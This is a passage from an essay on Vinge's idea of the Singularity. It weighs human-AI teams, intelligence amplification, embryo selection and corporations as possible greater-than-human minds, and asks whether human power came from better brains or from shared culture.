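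Edwards could still see some things the engines missed. In one game from the final, he planned to lure an opponent's pawn forward over a long series of quiet moves, further ahead than the engines could search. But he judged that the last stage would take more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a draw under the rules of chess. He tried something else, and the game still ended in a draw.

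The lack of wins does not by itself prove that humans add nothing. If both sides play almost perfectly and perfect play leads to a draw, even a superb adviser has nothing to improve. Chess may have less room for a greater mind than science does. Shoresh found that human and machine abilities can still complement each other in principle. He combined an engine with a program trained to imitate human moves, and the simulated team showed high potential for synergy, but someone or something must still know when to listen to the weaker partner.

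Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that as chess engines improve, the human partner's skill at chess matters less, while choosing, tuning and supervising the engines matters more. Once an engine is far stronger than its partner, a person who overrules it is more likely to spoil a good move than to improve it. The post about centaur chess suggests that machines may later take over the supervision too.

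### Do people and AI think better together?

Experiments outside chess have produced much the same pattern. Two comparisons matter here, which Ciancarini and Pareschi write as follows, where P is performance, H is the human, A is the AI and H + A is the two together:

Augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

Synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is positive if the AI helps the person. Synergy is positive only if the pair also beats whichever of them is better alone.

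In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. One set of experiments they discuss used the same design for several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. Augmentation, the pair's gain over people alone, was therefore 14 points, but synergy, its gain over the better of the two alone, was minus 4. When identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent, so synergy was plus 9.

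The difference probably comes from how well people judged when to trust the AI. In almost all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging which of its answers to accept. Across all the experiments, pairs gained when the human was the stronger partner and lost when the AI was. This is bad news for IA, because as AI improves, it becomes the stronger partner on more tasks.

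By 2026 there were enough experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to repeat the analysis. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and included 420 papers, almost none of which had appeared in the earlier collection. The two analyses express their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread:

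| Comparison | Analysis of 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | Analysis of 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI together against the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human and AI together against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means the average assisted person does better than about 70 per cent of unassisted people. The loss in the second row is larger in the newer analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't show that teamwork has become worse. The newer figure also rests on only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, and only small samples of their work were checked.

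Better methods of working together might change the result. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments with that arrangement may have differed in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the studies behind the 2024 result, looked at whether participants were told if their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. Most of the studies had given people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable, so someone who works with the same system for years may do much better than a volunteer who uses it for an hour.

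Under Vinge's definition, it matters whether a scientist working with an AI is compared with unaided scientists or with the AI alone. If she surpasses every scientist without an AI, augmentation may be enough by itself to produce a greater-than-human mind. But if the AI would do better without her, it is already the greater mind. Intelligence amplification (IA) is therefore a separate route to greater-than-human intelligence only as long as the human adds something.

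### Closer links and better brains

Vinge hoped for a closer connection with computers than reading advice on a screen. He thought direct links into the brain might be feasible at low speeds, because people learn so flexibly that surgeons might not have to choose the target neurons precisely. He wrote that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims. At 5 bits a letter, that is 20 letters a second, or about 200 words a minute, which is faster than most people can type and would transform the life of someone who could not speak or move. But dictating to a computer at that speed would hardly make a healthy person a greater mind.

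To get much more information into a brain, Vinge considered plugging into the optic nerve, which might carry about a million bits per second. That would require detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. But people already receive information through the optic nerve whenever they look at a screen, and the difficulty lies in understanding it. Vinge wrote that adding a new path alongside the existing ones would be "vastly more intractable". He suggested that a brain might learn to use a new path if the electrodes were present while the brain was forming in the embryo. He proposed experiments on animals, but expected no success at amplifying intelligence in the early years.

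A faster link would not fix the problem in the hotel-review experiment either, because someone who can't tell when the AI is wrong still couldn't tell if its answers arrived sooner. The two would become something like one mind only if the link let the person share in the AI's reasoning or let the AI correct the person's.

The biological route faces a different limit. One proposal is embryo selection, in which parents who use in vitro fertilisation choose among several embryos with the help of a genetic score for intelligence. The expected gain from one round is roughly

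gain = i × r × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the genetic differences between the embryos, r is the correlation between the score and those differences, and i is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos is above the average. For ten embryos, i is about 1.54.

Suppose σ is 7.5 IQ points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then give an expected gain of about 11.5 points with a perfect score (r = 1), but only about 3.5 with r = 0.3. Adding more embryos brings diminishing gains. With a perfect score, the best of a hundred would exceed the average by about 2.5 standard deviations, compared with about 1.5 for the best of ten. Even with a perfect score, a child chosen from ten embryos of average parents would have an expected IQ of about 111, which more than a fifth of people exceed.

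One round of embryo selection would probably not produce a greater-than-human mind. Repeated selection might eventually do so, but each round would normally take a generation. If laboratories learned to grow eggs and sperm from embryos, they could shorten the earlier rounds, but the children born after the final round would still need about twenty years to grow up. Children selected this way might do a great deal of good long before any of them surpassed every other human. They might also design an AI.

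### Whose values would the new mind have?

An enhanced human would begin with human memories and loyalties, which is probably the main attraction of intelligence amplification (IA). Vinge thought that if people could tailor the Singularity to their most extravagant hopes, they would want humans to become their own successors, so that knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. In this hoped-for outcome, people who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and might even seem to be the "masters of godlike slaves".

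Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly safer than AI, but could not. One of his early readers pointed out that IA for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and a person with vastly greater powers might keep that habit. Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon".

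An AI might be safer than an enhanced human because it would lack evolved rivalry, but only if its makers succeeded in giving it benign aims. It would also lack evolved affection. Today's AI is not free of human influence either, because engineers train it largely on what people have written, which includes a great deal about competition and revenge. Even so, people have thousands of years of experience judging one another's motives and very little judging an AI's, so they would at least know more about an enhanced human at the start.

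An enhanced person's human origins would give them a reason to care about other people, but that reason might not survive further enhancement. Vinge argued that a mind would have to grow to live forever, because otherwise it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. As it grew, it might eventually look back and feel little for the person it had once been. He recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" of Good's that would suit a world with such minds, roughly that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of Vinge's friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what a superior mind would gain by following it.

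### How suddenly, and for how many?

The human routes would probably begin more slowly. Children take years to grow up, and surgeons operate on one patient at a time, so other people would have some chance to notice and respond. In his replies to the commentators of 1998, Vinge wrote that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer". He imagined a hard takeoff as a race between two states, each convinced that the first to create a superintelligence would win for good. As spies reported the other side's progress, the race would come down to a few final hours in which both states took enormous risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

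But a change that starts slowly with human enhancement could still speed up. Enhanced engineers could build the AI that unenhanced engineers had failed to build, and the change might then become as abrupt as if AI had come first. Vinge also expected advances in AI and IA to help each other. The route may therefore affect only which kind of greater mind appears first and how much warning people get.

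Max More thought greater intelligence would most probably come from better integration of humans and machines. He thought this could quickly become widespread, with billions of augmented people working through firms and networks instead of one superintelligence working alone. On this view, the Singularity, which he preferred to call the "Surge", would spread through a population as literacy did.

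Vinge expected any such spread to be uneven. He thought geography would matter less than before, because new technology would be so much better and so easy to install that people would adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old. There might still be something like a third world, but it would be scattered through every country, perhaps "city block by city block", and he expected this to cause acute social strains. For example, most pupils at one school might have an implant while none at a neighbouring school do, and pupils from both would later apply for the same jobs.

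How widely the benefits spread depends at least as much on price and control as on whether the greater mind is an AI or an enhanced human. A company could let a billion people use copies of one AI within weeks, while an enhancement operation costing ten million pounds would be limited to the very rich for years. An army could keep either one secret. More's expectation holds only if ordinary people can afford enhancement and nobody can keep it to themselves.

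### A more social event under the same definition

Enhancement would probably make the causes and course of the Singularity more social. Parents would decide whether to select embryos, employers whether to prefer people with implants, and governments whether to pay for enhancement for people who couldn't afford it. These decisions would determine how many greater minds existed and who they were. An AI project also depends on investors, staff and laws, but it could create the first greater-than-human mind without most people making any decision about it.

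Vinge's definition still requires a mind that surpasses the best human minds. A single enhanced physicist who did so would meet it, even if she told nobody. Enhancement that made everyone on Earth a little cleverer would not meet it if nobody surpassed the best minds of the past, though society might change enormously. The comparison must be with unaltered humans, because otherwise a population whose intelligence rose together could keep redefining "human" as its own level, and the Singularity would keep receding, as Michael Lorrey had suggested.

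The kind of mind does change how the event looks to those living through it. If the greater mind were an AI, progress would presumably become harder for everyone to understand, as Vinge expected. With IA, the enhanced people would understand it even if others could not, and Vinge conceded on the list that "augmented participants might take it in stride".

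## Are corporations, markets and networks already superhuman intelligences?

Boeing can design an airliner, which no single engineer could do. A company combines thousands of people with thousands of computers, much as intelligence amplification combines one person with one computer. If the smaller combination could bring about the Singularity, a defender of Vinge's definition needs a reason to exclude the larger one. Otherwise, large organisations could already have brought it about, since they have existed for centuries.

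### Sullivan's argument that it has already happened

Damien Sullivan made the case in the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged in September 1998, under the title "Singularity: been there, done that". He began with Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which civilisations in a region called the High Beyond make devices that people in lower regions cannot copy, even when they understand them. The inhabitants of the High Beyond are much like everyone else, but faster communication lets them organise themselves in more complex ways.

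Sullivan then wrote almost the same paragraph again with "the West" in place of the High Beyond. Literacy, reliable contracts, secure property and a working price system let strangers cooperate on projects too big for any of them to grasp. As an explanation of why some countries are rich, this is thin, and it leaves out empire altogether. But Sullivan needed it only to show that better organisation can have large effects without cleverer individuals. His argument ran roughly as follows:

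1. No one person, he had heard, can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel.
2. Firms produce both.
3. People can therefore already create superintelligences, which make things "our minds aren't big enough to grasp".
4. Language, money, writing and law made such firms possible.
5. As far as superhuman beings and accomplishments go, the Singularity has happened, or we are in the middle of it.

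He did not claim that firms have a superhuman consciousness. A human chief executive makes the decisions, but bases them on more preparatory work than any one person could do. In his replies to Hanson's commentators, Vinge imagined a superhuman mind much like this, with an "apex agent" that might be no deeper than a human. If that arrangement inside a computer would count as a greater mind, it is hard to see why a chief executive with a hundred thousand staff would not.

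The third step is weaker than it looks. No one person understands a whole 747, but different people understand the wing, the hydraulics and the other parts, so the firm has not gone beyond what people can understand. Vinge's comparison with goldfish requires something that nobody could follow even piece by piece. Sullivan did not expect that of AI either, since he thought that people could understand superintelligences. His argument therefore works against defining a greater mind by what it can do, but much less against defining it as one beyond our understanding.

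Sullivan also thought that linking people's brains directly would be a revolution for individuals but would change little above the human level. Training would be cheaper, and people might be more honest because they would have less self-interest, but the type of process would be "exactly the same" as in the West today. Direct links would not guarantee good sense either. A firm can do something stupid because its chief executive had the wrong data, but individual people also contradict themselves and use the wrong word, even though the parts of a brain are connected by very fast links.

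### Vinge's networks and Stock's Metaman

Vinge had included groups himself, so he could not answer that his definition covered only single minds. One of the projects he proposed in 1993 was "groupware", software that would link the members of a team. He wanted its designers to regard the team as a "combination organism" and to invent rules of order that might keep the group's attention on the problem and separate each member's expertise from that member's ego. The goal was a team more effective than its members, which he evidently did not take for granted. He limited the idea to project teams because in a political meeting the software would simply strengthen whoever made the rules.

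Vinge thought that the internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list and might bring about the Singularity first. He believed that even in 1993, computer systems would have broken under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups where system administrators helped one another. People and machines were already doing together what neither could do alone, but Vinge still put the Singularity in the future, so he must have required something more.

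A 1996 essay that Vinge attached to his replies treats business corporations, along with bacteria, as models for post-human life. Bacteria pass genes to very different types of bacteria, so a successful solution can outlive the strain that first had it. Corporations also compete without losing much knowledge, because the staff and ideas of a failed firm often move to others. They merge and split too, so what counts as one "self" keeps changing size. Vinge imagined a network of billions of nodes that would join up for a hard problem and break into smaller minds afterwards. But many of those nodes would themselves have superhuman power. He wrote that talk of present-day corporations as living creatures was only "a whimsy or a legal contrivance", or an excuse for tyranny.

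Gregory Stock's Metaman is a single organism made up of people and machines. In 1998 Vinge expected it to arrive through a very gentle takeoff, whereas the member of the 1982 audience thought it had arrived centuries earlier. Their disagreement seems to depend on whether the organism must "wake up", and Vinge gave no test for that. David Brin described another possibility from his novel *Earth*, where people remain individuals while also contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness. He much preferred this to the usual version, in which one great being absorbs everybody and thinks one thought at a time.

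The organism in Metaman might have become aware in 1850, or might do so in 2050, and a person inside it might notice no difference. Without a test for waking, no one could ever know whether a Singularity defined by that awareness had occurred. Ability is easier to observe, but if ability is enough, Sullivan's firms also count as superhuman intelligences.

### A Singularity without a mind

The statistician Cosma Shalizi also put the Singularity in the past, for quite different reasons. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) identified it with the industrial revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and wrote that it was over by the end of 1918. He found in that period each of the features people expect of a Singularity. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, human life changed profoundly, old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion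 with machines. Vast, inhuman information-processing systems also emerged, including the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy.

A market shows what he meant by information processing. Suppose frost destroys much of Brazil's coffee crop. The price rises, and a café owner in Oslo who has never heard of the frost buys less coffee, while a farmer in Vietnam plants more. Millions of people respond in a coordinated way, though nobody has worked out how the world should respond. Sullivan called this a "Great Market", an ocean of minds in which firms form and dissolve. For the Second World War it produced a huge military machine, most of which turned back into civilian firms afterwards.

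Sullivan considers such a system a superintelligence, or at least thinks it contains some. Shalizi called these networks ceaselessly calculating but "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", and thought that words like "purpose" made them sound too human. His Singularity is therefore a social event, because a new kind of social system changed human life without any greater mind. It would count as a singularity in von Neumann's sense, since the affairs of an agrarian world could not continue as before, but not in Vinge's, which requires greater-than-human intelligence.

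Shalizi's post is short and deliberately provocative, and its dates are open to argument. The economic historian Brad DeLong reproduced it and, in *As Cosma Shalizi says the singularity*, divided modern history into two stages. In the first, from about 1750 to 1870, the British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities. In the second, from 1870 to 2010, the patterns that the human world is likely to grow into took shape. By his account, nearly a century of the decisive change came after Shalizi's closing date.

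### Breadth without depth

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI safety, is the most detailed reply to the claim that companies are superintelligent. It accepts that a company far outdoes any individual at work that many people can do side by side. For example, Boeing's best airliner is much better than the best that one Boeing engineer could design. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a game of Go in 2010, it could have found the strongest player on its staff but probably could not have played much better than that person, and so would have lost to the world champion.

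A rule from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows why adding people helps with some work and not with other work. If n people can share a fraction f of a task equally, and the rest must happen one step after another, the group finishes faster than one person by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

With f = 0.9, a thousand people finish about 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of people can reach 10 times. The formula also overestimates how fast real companies work, because it ignores the time people spend explaining things to one another. Sullivan pointed out that most human intelligence goes to the "overhead of being human", which for him included seeing, hearing and coping with office politics. A firm with a hundred thousand employees therefore has far less than a hundred thousand brains' worth of thought to apply to its products.

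Arbital makes three further points against the comparison. A company thinks no faster than its staff. Its cleverest employee can often see a better strategy than the one it is following. And it cannot do much to improve its own intelligence, because that intelligence consists almost entirely of human brains. Few companies try even the modest improvements available, such as internal prediction markets, where staff bet on whether a project will finish on time. Managers may dislike these markets because the answers embarrass them.

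A fair objection to the comparison with Go is that a company can build a system that plays the game. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. If that is right, DeepMind became a superhuman Go player. But AlphaGo did the playing, and it would have played just as well without DeepMind's staff. The company got past the limit by creating a separate system that did not share it, which is roughly what Good expected the designers of an ultraintelligent machine to do.

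### Kasparov against the World

People often cite one chess game to show that a crowd cannot outthink a genius. Microsoft organised it in 1999, and *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes the format. Garry Kasparov played White against anyone who joined over the internet. Four players aged 14 to 19 each independently recommended a move for Black, then the public voted, and the move with the most votes became Black's move. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Three years earlier another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a voting public, so the organisers gave this one expert advice, a discussion forum and a day and a half for each move.

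Kasparov won his chess game against the voters at move 62, after four months, when 51 per cent of them chose to resign (Microsoft, 1999). *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* uses the result to argue that a group cannot do much better at strategy than its best member. It adds that several fairly good players of the computer game StarCraft, controlling one army together, will still lose to a single very good one.

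Individual players found several of the moves that the voters chose. At move 10 Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, found a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game. She persuaded another adviser to recommend it, and 53 per cent of the voters chose it. At move 15 the idea that won the vote came from Jon Speelman, an English grandmaster. At move 18 the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman found a subtle pawn move, which Krush recommended. The other three advisers preferred a knight move, but the pawn move won by 43 per cent to 35.

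A simple model of voting helps to explain how the team did so well. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, studied what happens when each voter independently has a probability p of choosing the better of two options. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if p = 0.6, but only about 2 per cent of the time if p = 0.4. A majority vote is therefore more reliable than a single voter when most people can see the better option, and less reliable when only a few can, as is usually the case with a deep chess move.

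Krush got around this by building a public tree of moves and countermoves, with the best arguments for and against each line. Michael Nielsen, the physicist who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, describes the tree in *Kasparov versus the World*, his later study of the game. Voters who could never have found the pawn move could follow the reasons for it, which raised p. From move 10 to move 50, her recommendation won every vote.

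Kasparov would ordinarily have beaten Krush easily, according to Nielsen, yet he said that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Marko and Haworth quote him in their abstract calling it "the most complex in chess history". So the team, with Krush at its centre, played well above her level. It is less clear that it played above the level of its strongest contributor, since several grandmasters helped. Members of the team also used chess programs, while Kasparov consulted two advisers and had the advantage of moving first.

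One game cannot settle much, but it shows that "breadth without depth" is too simple. Krush, Speelman and Khalifman each supplied an idea at a different point in the same line of play. If different people find the successive steps and the rest can recognise a good one, a group can reach a position that none of its members would have reached alone. Science largely works this way. But the group could not find a step that was beyond every member, and it probably needed one or two of those against Kasparov.

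### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the timeline of early ideas about AI, reportedly also objected that organisations should not count as intelligences because they are less versatile than people. *Intelligence explosion in organizations*, which reports this objection, replies that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations are very good at bringing about what they prefer. This shows that organisations are powerful, but Deep Blue was powerful at chess without being versatile. The reply doesn't show that an organisation that does one thing well will also do other things well.

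People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor for general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources.

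Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of the two studies, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and it also predicted how well a group would later play draughts against a computer. The members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.15 with this factor, compared with 0.26 for their average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored worse.

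Other psychologists doubted both results. Credé and Howardson reanalysed the data in 2017 and argued that the data did not support a general factor. That year, Bates and Gupta ran three studies and found that members' IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Riedl and colleagues (*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a single factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill did. Woolley was one of Riedl's co-authors, so this was not an independent check, but its sample was far larger than the critics' samples.

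If the factor is real, it partly answers Muehlhauser, because small groups then have a general ability that their members' individual intelligence does not fully explain. It supports Sullivan less, because the experiments compared groups with other groups, and a group can be more intelligent than most groups without being more intelligent than its most intelligent member. None of the experiments tested an organisation the size of Boeing.

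### A technology for using other people's knowledge

Some researchers group today's AI with organisations rather than minds, which complicates the comparison between the two. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued that it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compared them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A price sums up what millions of buyers and sellers know, and a language model similarly sums up what millions of people have written. On this view, a better model would be more like a better library or market than a new kind of mind.

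This describes well where the models' abilities come from, but it is weaker as an argument that they cannot be minds. A physicist also learned nearly everything she knows from other people, and she still has a mind. Whether a system is a mind depends on what it can do with the material it has learned. A model that only retrieved and rearranged text would be like a library, but AI agents now write programs, run them, read the errors and try again, which makes them more like a bureaucracy.

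In 2026, Evans took the social view further with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, arguing that the next intelligence explosion will be plural, arising among many interacting minds rather than from a single machine that leaves everyone behind. This resembles Vinge's network of 1996 and Max More's expectation that billions of augmented people would work through firms. Unlike Good's explosion, a plural one would not need better designers, because it could come from better ways for minds to work together.

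A network of AIs would face some of the same limits as a company. Its members would also have to divide up the work, so Amdahl's law would apply to them too. Voting might help them less than it helps people. If a thousand and one AIs each had a 60 per cent chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, the majority would almost never be wrong. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If they all failed on the same questions, the majority would be right only 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single copy. A crowd of people with different training has an advantage because they are less likely to share the same mistakes.

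AIs also have some advantages that a company cannot acquire. Besides software's advantages over brains in speed, copying and rewriting, Arbital lists the possibility of an AI becoming one bigger mind, whereas a company can only hire more people and have them talk. Some problems may need a single mind that holds all the parts at once, and many specialists communicating with each other will not solve those. Real AIs may or may not be able to grow in this way, but nothing about being an AI rules it out, while a company cannot do it because it is made up of people with human brains.

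### What would exclude a company?

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* summarises Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence correspond roughly to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. The third kind, collective superintelligence, is a system of many smaller minds that together perform far better than any of them does alone. Companies come closest to this kind, but Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. This is a higher standard than Good's comparison of his machine with the cleverest individual, because a collective superintelligence has to outperform Boeing and the whole of present-day science.

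A definition of superhuman intelligence can exclude companies in several ways, and each has consequences for AI. The table compares a large company with two imaginary networks of AIs, each about as capable as a good engineer but much faster. The AIs in one network send each other written messages, while those in the other share their internal states directly.

| What a greater mind must do | Large company | AIs that exchange messages | AIs that share internal states |
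|---|---|---|---|
| Outdo every individual at some important intellectual work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Think with new hardware | Only its computers do | Yes | Yes |
| Think faster than a person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Find steps that no member could find alone | Seldom, if ever | Uncertain | Perhaps |
| Have parts joined closely enough to form one self | No | No | Perhaps |
| Outdo the best human organisations | No, since it is one of them | Only if the network is large or fast enough | Only if the network is large or fast enough |

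The hardware condition, which Yudkowsky added in 2000, includes both networks and excludes most of the company, regardless of how well any of them thinks. If a company and a network of AIs designed equally good airliners in the same time, calling only the network a greater mind would reflect a difference in what they were made of rather than in their intelligence.

Vinge hinted at a better test when he suggested that people might one day distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. The two halves of a brain exchange information quickly enough to make one person, but two colleagues talking over lunch do not. By this test a company is a society, because its members are connected only by speech and writing. AIs that sent each other messages in English would also be a society, no matter how many there were or how fast they ran, and they would have to share far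 more than messages to form a single greater mind.

The answer is different if intelligence is judged by speed. A company cannot think faster than its staff, but both networks can, so both would be at least weakly superhuman. The fast network might do a century of engineering in a year, even if none of its members were more insightful than a good engineer. By this standard, Vinge could count that network as superhuman without also counting a company like Boeing.

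Sullivan's conclusion follows if an intelligence counts as greater than human whenever it outdoes every individual at important intellectual work. By that standard, people crossed the threshold long ago, at the latest with the great firms and bureaucracies of the nineteenth century, and an AI network that crossed it again would be no more a singularity than they were. The conclusion doesn't follow if a greater mind must also be faster, or deeper than its best member, or a single self. Those conditions are reasonable, but a defender of Vinge has to apply them to machines as well. A thousand AIs that outdo every human engineer only because there are a thousand of them would qualify no more than Boeing, which did the same decades ago.

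## Did humans become powerful through better brains or through shared culture?

It can be as hard to divide the credit between single minds and groups for the whole human species as it is for Boeing. Humans farm a large part of the Earth's land and have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees, among their closest living relatives, survive in shrinking forests. When Vinge tried in 1993 to describe what would follow the Singularity, he wrote that he had only analogies to point to, and the one he named was the rise of humankind. Yudkowsky has argued from the same event in much more detail. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

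1. A modest change in brains gave one species control of the planet.
2. The human brain is not the best possible, so technology could bring about another change of at least that size.
3. Another such change would have effects as large as the first.
4. The creation of greater-than-human intelligence would therefore transform the world as thoroughly as the rise of humans did.

Yudkowsky gave reasons to think the biological change was modest. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, its overall anatomy is much the same, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species. Human power also depends on cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. If culture accounts for most of that power, the first premise is false, and humans' rise to power, the best precedent for a cognitive Singularity,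 was largely a social event.

### What the growth of the brain shows

Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for signs that intelligence gets harder to improve as it grows. If each improvement took ten times as much effort as the last, a self-improving AI would soon stall, and evolution should have stalled too. He found no sign that it had. By his figures, about 3.2 million years separate the early human relative *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and only about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*.

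He admitted that these are just named fossils, and that the comparison works only if the two steps improved thinking by similar amounts. To support that assumption, he pointed to preserved tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which matters for speech. He thought this evidence, like the growth in brain size, suggested steady or slightly accelerating progress.

His best evidence is that the brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with only 19 per cent. If extra thought were worth little, natural selection would favour saving that energy, and the brain would shrink. But our ancestors' brains grew, so extra thought must have been worth the energy it used. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which lamps become cheaper to run and people may light so many more rooms that they spend more on lighting than before.

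Someone could object that competition between early humans came to depend more and more on brains, so evolution worked much harder on them and kept up its pace even though each improvement was harder to find. Yudkowsky answered with a result from population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction s, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. In a population of N, this takes about

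2 ln(N) / s generations

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. With a hundredth of that advantage, the chance falls to 0.06 per cent and the time rises to about 87,500 generations, or more than two million years at 25 years each. Evolution would have almost stopped if mutations had brought benefits that small, so even if selection became stronger, each successful mutation must still have brought a considerable benefit.

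The benefit in this formula is surviving offspring, though, not better thinking. Yudkowsky saw that if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny difference in ability can bring a large reproductive advantage. Culture could also magnify small differences. A child who learns a little better from adults may gain a whole set of techniques for making fire, traps and clothing, which help with survival far more than a slight edge in reasoning.

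Brain growth therefore shows that bigger brains were useful, but not what for. *The lemur baseline*, a study of lemurs' mental abilities, lists several explanations for primates' large brains. Large brains may have helped primates learn and remember in general, find and extract food, or compete and cooperate in large groups. More than one of these explanations could be true.

Culture may also have helped brains improve. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orang-utans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both live in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the hypothesis that species with more chances to learn from others evolve brains that are also better at learning alone. But the Sumatrans were also more cautious and explored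 less roughly, so temperament may explain part of their success. Two species are also a small sample.

### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

Hanson gave a social explanation in his 1998 critique of Vinge. He thought general language was arguably the most important recent step in evolution, and that it may have grown out of the complex social life of large tribes. Animals have impressive skills but can hardly pass on what they have learned. Once humans combined skills with language, innovations in tools, farming and social organisation could spread quickly to people who would never have thought of them. Language needed a change in the brain, so this account also begins with a cognitive event, though most of the growth that followed came from the spread of ideas.

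The timing supports Hanson. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, while farming is little more than 10,000 years old and the first cities are younger still. For most of that time, people with brains much like ours lived in small bands and controlled very little. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, which includes using technology. On their account, human intelligence has not changed much, so the growth of human power must have come mainly from techne.

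Defenders of the cognitive reading have two replies. The first is that brains may have kept changing. Yudkowsky mentioned a claim that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold after farming began, though he thought much of this might involve skin colour and the digestion of milk and wheat. The second is that growth from a tiny base looks like stagnation for a long time. If human knowledge doubled every 10,000 years at first, it would have taken 100,000 years to grow a thousandfold, and even that may not have been enough to build a city. The delay therefore shows that better brains were not enough by themselves, but they may still have started the process.

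We can easily overestimate what one brain contributes because we see it surrounded by other people's inventions. Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, imagines an alien scientist who compares the Moon landings with chimpanzees' use of rocks to crack nuts, and concludes that individual humans are much cleverer than they are. A person dropped alone in the jungle might find some food but could not build a rocket. Stewart-Williams doubts that any one person could design even a kayak from scratch.

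The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans became powerful through shared culture. He described human groups as "collective brains", which produce techniques that no member could have worked out alone. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. Boiling alone removes the bitterness, so a person might reasonably stop there, but the remaining cyanide could make them ill years later. They would find it very hard to connect the illness with the missing steps. People stay healthy by copying the whole procedure, even if they cannot explain it.

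If Henrich is right, a larger group should keep difficult techniques more easily. If each young person independently has a one in five chance of mastering such a technique, the chance that nobody masters it is 64 per cent (0.8²) with two learners and about 3 per cent (0.8¹⁶) with sixteen. Once one person has mastered it, others can learn from that person.

In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. The players could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net, and learn from one another's attempts. Larger groups lost less of what they knew, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills. The players in the large groups presumably had no better brains than those in the small ones, so group size can matter a great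 deal by itself. But all the players were human, and chimpanzees might gain nothing from being in a larger group.

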